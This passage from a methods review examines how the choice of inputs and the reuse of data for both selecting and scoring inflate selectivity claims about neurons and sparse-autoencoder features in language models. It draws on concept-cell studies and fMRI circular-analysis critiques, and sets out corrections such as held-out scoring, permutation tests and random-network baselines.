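Changing the dataset made the scores unreliable, but so did drawing new examples from the same dataset. The low reliability across datasets is therefore weak evidence that the features change their meaning, since most of it could come from judging each feature on too few examples. Average scores don't show this unreliability. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 in all four datasets while individual features moved up and down the ranking.

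Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten best features in two general collections of web text, the Pile and C4. The overlap was smaller than chance would predict, but with 250 features, chance predicts an overlap of only 0.4 features, so this comparison means little. The inputs had a clearer effect on which features the researchers could score. Requiring ten activating examples per feature excluded 51 percent of the features in Apertus, a form of missed-cell bias.

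### One word with two meanings

The inputs can also make a unit look less selective than it is. A neuron that detects the word "bank" will respond to it in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers, and a researcher may count these as two unrelated concepts and call the neuron polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested this with 407 nouns and verbs that have at least two distinct meanings, using sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word.

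Researchers measured how similar neurons' activations were for pairs of sentences that shared both a word and its meaning, only the word, only the meaning, or neither. In all nine models tested, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

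To compare layers, they divided this difference by the full range of overlap:

(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (both the same − both different).

In GPT-2, the result fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Later layers distinguish meanings better, but the word itself still matters more than its meaning.

Next, they looked for individual neurons that detect words. For each word, they chose the neurons that responded most consistently to it and most differently to other words, without using the labels for meaning. They then compared each neuron's average activations for the word's two meanings. They called a neuron sense-blind if the averages differed by less than half a standard deviation, and sense-selective if they differed by more than two. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of the word detectors were sense-blind, 0.1 percent were sense-selective, and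 the rest fell in between.

The true share of word detectors that respond equally to both meanings may be higher than 67.3 percent. With only about ten sentences per meaning, a neuron that responded equally to both would still have about a 28 percent chance of showing a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The result is therefore close to what we would expect if almost none of the word detectors distinguished the two meanings, although noise could hide small differences.

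Ait Hou and Hwa then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a word's meaning from different groups of neurons. The probes were 91.1 percent accurate with sense-selective neurons, 68.9 percent with random neurons and 41.9 percent with sense-blind neurons, where guessing would give about 50 percent. With each group, probes identified the word itself about 85 percent of the time. The gap between 91.1 and 41.9 percent arises partly because the researchers defined the groups by how well they separate the meanings. The result for random neurons is more informative because it indicates that ordinary neurons carry some information about meaning.

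In an ablation test on 53 words, the activations of 142 neurons from each group were replaced with their averages. The table gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, for sentences with each meaning.

| Neurons replaced | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
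| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing neurons selective for meaning B made the model much worse at predicting sentences with that meaning and barely affected its predictions of the others. The result for meaning A is less convincing, because replacing random neurons changed perplexity more than replacing selective ones did, though in the opposite direction. The paper reports that ablating selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones, but this figure averages the two meanings and depends mostly on meaning B. In a separate test, ablating selective neurons reduced the model's accuracy at identifying meanings by 8 percentage points from 73 percent, while ablating sense-blind neurons reduced it by less than one point.

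The 67.3 percent is a share of neurons chosen for detecting words, so it does not mean that two thirds of polysemantic neurons are word detectors. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected an ordinary polysemanticity score for word detection, they reclassified only 6.5 percent of the neurons it had flagged in one layer of GPT-2, and 10.4 percent on average over all layers. They consider this a lower limit, because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

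Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18 and 36 percent of the features active for a word with two meanings did not distinguish those meanings. An autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. One GPT-2 feature responded to 232 of the words regardless of meaning, although its automatic label was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it represents word form. But the feature was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs and responded to "church", "kick" and "cell", so it does not detect any particular word. The label is clearly wrong, but the study does not establish what the correct label is.

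### Choosing a name for a unit

The label "Jennifer Aniston cell" also depended on the pictures shown. In *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (Scientific American, 2013), Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch say they found the cell's response to Lisa Kudrow only when they repeated the experiment the next day with many more pictures related to Aniston. A wider label, such as "the two blond women from *Friends*", would cover both actresses. Another cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, who are characters in *Star Wars*.

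Neither the narrow nor the wide label fits the Aniston cell perfectly. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021) notes that the cell did not respond when Aniston appeared next to Brad Pitt, but did respond to Kudrow on her own. According to *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (2018), most cells that respond to several things respond to each in the same way, so the strength of their responses does not show which of them is the main one.

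Researchers can test the predictions of a wide label. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, asked 12 patients to rate how strongly they associated 10 to 15 pictures with one another. One cell responded to three of a patient's relatives and two celebrities. The patient's average rating was 0.89 for pairs of pictures that both activated the cell, and 0.12 for pairs in which only one did. But the cell did not respond to another of the patient's relatives.

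De Falco and colleagues found the same tendency in 261 units from 49 patients, this time measuring association by how often two names appeared together on the web. If we renamed the Aniston cell "people associated with Aniston", its response to Kudrow would no longer be a false alarm. But the cell would probably fail to respond to most of the other people the new label covers, because it has only about a 4 percent chance of responding to each closely associated person.

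These cells may instead respond to how things look. Cao and colleagues propose that a cell responds to faces or objects within one region of a space of visual features, built from the activations of an image network. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that cells in a related study took 438 milliseconds to respond to individual faces, which is too slow for visual perception, and that the regions in that study had arbitrary shapes. De Falco and colleagues also tested three measures of visual similarity, and all three were worse than association at explaining which pictures activated the same cell.

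### What different inputs can rule out

Random inputs from a broad collection show how often a unit responds and whether it responds to common things its label doesn't cover, but they seldom include the rare cases that would distinguish two similar labels. Suppose "bank" makes up one token in 20,000 and refers to a river in one of every 50 uses. A million random tokens would contain about 50 uses of "bank", only one of them about a river, which is too few to tell a word detector from a finance detector. Human studies usually use pictures of familiar people and places, which are not a random sample.

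A second dataset can show that a pattern was peculiar to the first, as with neuron 221. But if the label fails on the second dataset, the unit may be mislabelled or specialised for the first kind of text. Even if the label holds, both datasets may lack the same concepts. Researchers also need to examine the top examples from each dataset separately, because one dataset can fill the whole combined list.

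Showing a concept in several formats tests whether a unit responds to more than a particular image or word. Of the 314 units in the study by Niediek and colleagues that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the written name. Visual similarity cannot explain those 86, because a name looks nothing like a face. The other 228 could still represent something more abstract than a picture. Rey and colleagues estimate that two pictures of the same person activate about 80 percent of the same cells, while a picture and a name activate only about 40 percent of the same cells. Adding formats does not test whether the unit also responds to other concepts. The cell that responded to Luke Skywalker's picture, written name and spoken name also responded to Yoda.

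Near misses are inputs that resemble the concept but lack it, such as a sentence about a river bank for a supposed finance unit. They can rule out an alternative label directly, but only if the researcher or a language model has already proposed that label. They are also weak evidence of how often the unit makes that kind of error in ordinary text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* selects up to 50 near misses per feature by finding texts where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. These can show that a description is too broad, but not that the feature itself responds to the wrong things, because the selection excludes every text that activates it. The counterexamples for the reasoning features did test whether the features respond to the wrong things, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts first and the researchers then measured whether each feature responded.

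## Whether units may be chosen and scored on the same data

Selectivity scores can be inflated even when the inputs represent the concept well, because the unit that scores highest in a search does so partly by luck. If the researcher reports that score, the reported selectivity includes the luck. Statisticians call this double dipping, because the researcher uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about double dipping to the 1940s and notes that it remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

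### Circular analysis in brain research

Two papers from 2009 made the problem widely known in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results. This often happens when researchers select cells or brain regions by one measure and then report a related measure from the same data. Every measurement combines a true effect with noise, and selection favours cells whose noise happens to push the measurement towards the effect being sought.

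*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers find that a treatment does not change the average firing rate of a population of neurons, so they group the neurons by their firing rate before the treatment. The neurons that had low rates now seem to fire faster. This would happen even if the treatment had no effect, because some of them had low rates only by chance.

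Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how large the distortion can be. They scanned people who were judging pictures in one of two tasks, using functional MRI, which estimates activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. They used all the data to select voxels that distinguished between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified the task with more than 90 percent accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. Separating the training and test scans did not help, because both halves had already influenced the choice of voxels. When the team selected voxels without the test scans, accuracy for the task fell to chance. Accuracy for the type of picture fell to about 75 percent, so the voxels did distinguish between types of picture, but less well than the first analysis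 had suggested.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. At least 57 contained a circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The team could not measure how large the distortions were, so they did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) found that many studies reported higher correlations than such unreliable measurements should allow. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 for personality tests and 0.7 for brain scans, the limit is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 teams that replied, 28 had selected voxels for their correlation with a trait and then reported the correlation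 in those voxels.

To show the effect of choosing and scoring voxels on the same data, Vul and colleagues simulated studies with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of random noise. They kept the voxels whose correlation with a random trait passed a significance test. With only 10 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to pass, so every voxel they kept was certain to correlate strongly with the trait.

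Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations”*, thought the criticism was overstated and partly restated the familiar problem of running many tests. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. These explanations are compatible, because reusing the data lets chance inflate the reported correlation, and the sample size determines by how much. With 100 people, the threshold in the simulation would fall from 0.7 to about 0.23.

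Both 2009 papers recommend selecting units on one part of the data and measuring them on another, or selecting them by something unrelated to the result, such as anatomy. Researchers can also cross-validate by swapping the parts and repeating the process, but they must redo the selection each time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues add that researchers can sometimes avoid selection by reporting results for every location.

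The 2005 study of concept cells partly met this standard, because it had separate screening and testing sessions. In the invariance test, a unit without a real preference had a 1 percent chance of scoring higher than all 99 random groups of pictures. But if a unit could pass the test with any of the 14 or so people and things in a session, about 13 percent of units without a real preference would pass. At that rate, about 17 of the 132 responsive units would pass by chance, well below the 51 that did pass.

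### A lucky winner among 500,000 units

A network unit always gives the same activation for the same input, so its score is exact and needs no correction if the researcher cares only about the inputs tested. But a claim that a unit represents extraversion concerns all texts about extraversion, and the unit's score depends partly on which texts happened to be chosen. Repeating a picture reduces the noise in a brain recording, but repeating an input to a network adds no information, so the researcher needs new inputs.

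Suppose a model has 500,000 units, none of which has any preference for a concept. A researcher tests them on 20 inputs that contain the concept and 20 controls, and calculates for each unit the standardised difference

d = (average activation with the concept − average activation without it) / standard deviation.

The true value of d is zero for every unit, and the standard error of each estimate is √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32. If the units are independent and their estimates roughly follow a normal distribution, the largest of the 500,000 estimates will be about 4.7 standard errors above zero. The best unit therefore has an estimated d of about 1.5 by chance alone. This looks impressive, because the average concept input activates that unit more strongly than about 93 percent of controls do. If the researcher must also estimate the standard deviation from the 40 inputs, the largest estimate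 is about 1.8.

More inputs reduce the luck:

| Inputs of each kind | Standard error of d | Highest d expected by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Searching fewer units helps much less. With 5,000 units instead of 500,000, and 20 inputs of each kind, the highest score expected by chance is still about 1.2.

Scoring the chosen unit on held-out data removes the bias. With 20 new concept inputs and 20 new controls, its expected d is zero, and the measured d will fall between −0.62 and 0.62 about 95 percent of the time.

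With few inputs, the search may also pick the wrong unit. Suppose one of the 500,000 units does prefer the concept, with a true d of 1. With 20 inputs of each kind, it has about a 6 percent chance of scoring higher than all the others. With 100 of each kind, the chance is about 99 percent. If the search picks the wrong unit, held-out data would reveal that this unit is not selective but would not identify the one that is.

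A correction for multiple tests limits false discoveries, but it does not correct the inflated scores of units with real effects. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 500,000 tests and a 5 percent error rate, a unit must score 5.2 standard errors above zero, which is a d of 1.64. A unit with no real effect that scored highest by chance would usually fail. But a unit with a true d of 1 can pass only if chance raises its score by at least 0.64, so its score is always inflated when it passes.

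### An audit of 17 language models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Yuqi Wu, Shengming Zhao and Jie Chen measured how much such choices affect the kinds of findings that have been published. They ran four types of experiment on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. They selected neurons and settings on one part of the data, scored them on another, and compared the scores with those that meaningless labels would produce.

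In one representative model, the neurons most selective for single concepts had a d′ (a standardised difference, like d) of about 6 on the data used to select them and about 2 on held-out data. For several concepts, the held-out score was below the level found for pseudo-concepts, sets of inputs whose label matches no real concept. An average of 2 still indicates strong selectivity, so probably some of the neurons were truly selective and others scored highly by chance.

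Small samples may explain much of the drop. In its steering experiments, the team used about three to eight sentences per concept and ten neutral ones. If the neuron scores came from five concept sentences and ten neutral ones, the standard error would be 0.55, and the highest-scoring of 500,000 neurons would score at least 2.6 by chance alone.

Wu and colleagues also forced the most selective neurons to stay active. The model's text got worse, but the model didn't write about the concept. It did when they added a direction that combined many neurons. For example, adding a direction for Paris changed a story about a woman looking out at her garden so that she looked out at the Eiffel Tower instead.

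#### Number and language neurons

The team tested number selectivity by giving each model the sentence "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40. On held-out data, the best neuron in each model still had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 with the size of the number. Held-out scoring could not recover neurons that respond most to a middle number, because their linear correlation is close to zero and they had already been ranked too low to be selected.

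The team repeated the test with numbers written as words to check that these neurons responded to size and not just to digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the responses to digits and words had average correlations of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The correlation was weaker in most Qwen models.

The results for language neurons also depended on how the neurons were ranked. When the researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, Chinese neurons were selective in all 17 models but English ones in only five. When they ranked neurons by how much more active they were in one language, Chinese and English neurons were each selective in seven of the nine models tested. These counts suggest that the difference between the languages disappeared, although Wu and colleagues describe the change as a reversal.

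#### Steering and the map of cities

Researchers who steer a model towards a concept must choose a layer and a strength, and they can also choose a setting that scored well by luck. One common method uses a fixed strength, which is a different share of normal activation in each model, so it made an unfair comparison when it suggested that larger Qwen models were easier to steer. Wu and colleagues adjusted for this. They chose the layer and strength on 18 of 24 concepts and scored them on the other six, repeating the process until every concept had served as a test. Steering worked at every size, with no clear trend. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase remains possible.

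Here, selecting on separate data removed inflation and also raised the share of concepts that passed the researchers' checks. Between 25 and 88 percent passed, depending on the model, when the researchers picked the layer and strength by hand, and 71 to 100 percent passed when they chose these settings on other concepts.

The result that held in every model was that a linear probe could predict the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from the model's activations after a phrase such as "The city of Paris". The probe explained 43 to 68 percent of the variation for cities left out of its training, and almost none when the researchers shuffled the coordinates. Wu and colleagues attribute the result's robustness to not having selected neurons. They did choose a layer, but they used held-out data for that too. The result might also have held because the effect is strong. Some of the probe's accuracy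 could come from information about which continent a city is on.

### Separate data for selection and scoring

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took their method directly from Vul and colleagues. They looked for neurons that help a model choose the true answer to a question over a false one, using 790 questions from the TruthfulQA dataset. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of each answer. They used half of the questions to select neurons that contributed strongly and often, and the other half to test, with a Bonferroni correction, whether each selected neuron favoured the true answers on average.

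They then set the surviving neurons to zero and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Truth neurons | Accuracy before | Random neurons off | Truth neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
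| Llama 3.1, 8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% |

The split protects the statistical test of each neuron from selection bias, but the accuracy figures are less independent of the selection. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, which they also used to select the neurons, and they tuned one of the selection thresholds by hand for each model after seeing that some values had little effect. Switching off the neurons also reduced accuracy on two other sets of questions, which is better evidence.

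It is also unclear what the neurons do. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50 percent, and OLMo 2 7B scored barely above that to begin with. Llama 3.1 fell well below 50 percent, which a loss of knowledge alone would not explain. Its neurons may help it answer in the required format. A control with random neurons does not rule this out, because most random neurons contribute little to any answer. A fairer control would use neurons that are equally influential but favour neither answer.

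Some experiments need more than two sets of data. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. It used one set of prompts to select the heads, another to calculate the fixed values that replaced their output, and a third to measure the effect. Each set also had its own names and sentence templates, so that a head could not do well just by responding to a name from an earlier set.

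Choosing units by their effect instead of their activity does not avoid the problem. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) scored autoencoder features on how much more strongly they respond to a target language (Hindi or Spanish) than to English, and on how much they raise the probability of words in the target language. They then ranked the features by the product of the two scores. Chance probably raised both scores for the top-ranked features. The team's tests on translation, question answering and summarisation are a better check than the ranking scores, because they measure something that was not used to select the features.

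### Comparing the winner with lucky winners

Researchers who cannot spare data for a separate test can use a permutation test on the maximum score, which estimates how high the best score would be if no unit were selective. They shuffle the labels, score every unit again and record only the highest score, then repeat this many times. If the best unit in the real data is selective, its score should exceed nearly all of these maximums. Comparing it with a typical shuffled score would be far too lenient. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, the test also accounts for units that behave alike, which provide fewer independent chances for a high score to arise by luck.

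Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, used this test on the 1,024 attention heads of the language model Mistral-7B to see whether any head represents demographic groups in a way that matches their opinions. Robbani measured how differently pairs of groups, such as young Democrats and older Republicans, answered real surveys and how differently each head responded to descriptions of the same groups, then correlated the two sets of differences.

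In 5 percent of shuffles, the best of the 1,024 heads still reached a correlation above a limit of 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. On the unshuffled data, the best heads exceeded this limit for all six types. To find out how much of their scores was luck, Robbani also selected heads on three of four prompt templates and scored them on the fourth, and selected them on half of the groups and scored them on the other half.

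| Type of group | Best head, same data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The two weakest results lost the largest share of their scores, as we would expect if luck had contributed more to them. All six winners had done better than chance in the permutation test, but only the held-out scores show how much weaker some of them are.

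Pseudo-concepts work in a similar way. The researcher groups unrelated inputs under one label, searches for the best unit for that label and records its score. The 99 random groups of pictures in the 2005 study served the same purpose. For a fair comparison, the search for a pseudo-concept must cover as many units as the search for the real concept. The groups should also match in size, since high scores by chance are more likely with smaller groups.

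### Whether the same unit wins again

A held-out score measures how good the chosen unit is, but another unit might have been chosen if the data had been slightly different. Researchers can test this with the bootstrap, which draws inputs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much a result varies.

Wu and colleagues had only 12 test sentences per language. They drew 3,000 new samples from these sentences but kept the selected language neurons fixed, so their margins of error reflect the choice of test sentences but not the uncertainty about which neurons to select. Measuring that uncertainty requires repeating the selection on every new sample.

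Robbani did this with 200 random halves of the groups instead of a bootstrap. For religion and party, one head won 87 times, whereas chance would give each head about 0.2 wins. For race and religion, the choice of head was nearly random. Mistral-7B may still represent those groups in a way that partly matches their opinions, but the data don't justify locating that representation in one head.

A unit that ranks first in only some repeats of the selection may still respond to the concept. If ten units respond equally well, each might rank first in a tenth of the repeats, and all ten could score well on held-out data. A stable ranking matters most when a researcher claims that a particular unit is special.

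### Untrained networks as a baseline

A result can be stronger than any obtained with shuffled labels and still have nothing to do with what a model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they did not correct for multiple tests, they found voxels that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result from a version of the language model BERT with random weights, in which many activation patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests would remove that result, but it would not remove effects that are much larger than chance and no larger than in an untrained network, which makes them harder to rule out.

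In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which highlighted words activated the feature. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well.

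Luck does not explain these scores, because they fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. A network with random weights still responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a description of the feature will be accurate. But the random networks lacked abstraction. Most of their features remained tied to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words.

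In Anthropic's 2023 study, shuffling the weights of a one-layer model made its features less interpretable. This is consistent with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found lower scores for the random versions of their smaller models. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, responded with measures based on labelled concepts. On most of them, autoencoders from a trained model did much better than those from a random one. But a probe could still identify concepts with 84 percent accuracy from the random model's activations, compared with 94 percent from the trained model's, so most of the probe's apparent success did not require the model to be trained.

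A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* reports that several researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' result but attributed part of it to the automated scoring. *SAEBench* also notes that it used a different scoring method, in which a language model picks out texts that activate a feature instead of judging highlighted words. But Gerasimov and colleagues used a similar method on GPT-2 with random weights, and many features again scored highly. Unlike the trained model's features, these did not recur when the researchers trained new autoencoders from other random starting points.

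Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained the rest on activations from Google's Gemma 2 model. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at changing specific facts in the model's output.

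The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because one of the strongest baselines was only partly random. Training could move each feature's direction until its cosine similarity to the starting direction fell to 0.8, so up to 36 percent of the direction's squared length could come from training. That is a lot in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. The result still shows that a high score does not require a fully learned set of features.

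An untrained baseline tests whether a unit's selectivity is evidence of what the network learned, so it matters most for claims about abstract concepts. It does not test whether the unit is selective, because a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is selective whether or not the network has been trained.

### Errors that remain after a split

If a dataset is narrow or confounded, a random split puts the same problem in both halves, so testing on the second half won't reveal it. Robbani's four templates describe each group with the same words, and groups with similar names often have similar opinions. A head that only tracks similar words would therefore do well on every template. Robbani used a separate language model to measure how similar the words were, then statistically removed the effect of that similarity. One head that had done well for all six types of group still matched the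 survey data for five of them, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.59. For the sixth, race and religion, the correlation fell to 0.23 and was no longer statistically significant.

Held-out data also becomes less useful if researchers use it repeatedly. If a team tries 20 ways of ranking units and reports the best held-out score, selection has inflated that score too, although choosing among 20 methods inflates it much less than choosing among 500,000 units. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow any amount of exploration in the first part of the data, provided that researchers do not use the second part to revise their choices.

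None of these corrections can recover units that never responded, and splitting the data can make missed-cell bias worse. A unit that responds to one input in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of responding at least once to 1,000 random inputs. If the researcher splits the inputs in half and requires a response in each half, the chance falls to 15 percent. The researcher would need about 3,200 inputs to restore it to 63 percent.

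Autoencoders can miss rare concepts before any scoring begins. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on those activations. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while still explaining 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Researchers can use held-out data to score the features an autoencoder found, but not the ones it missed.
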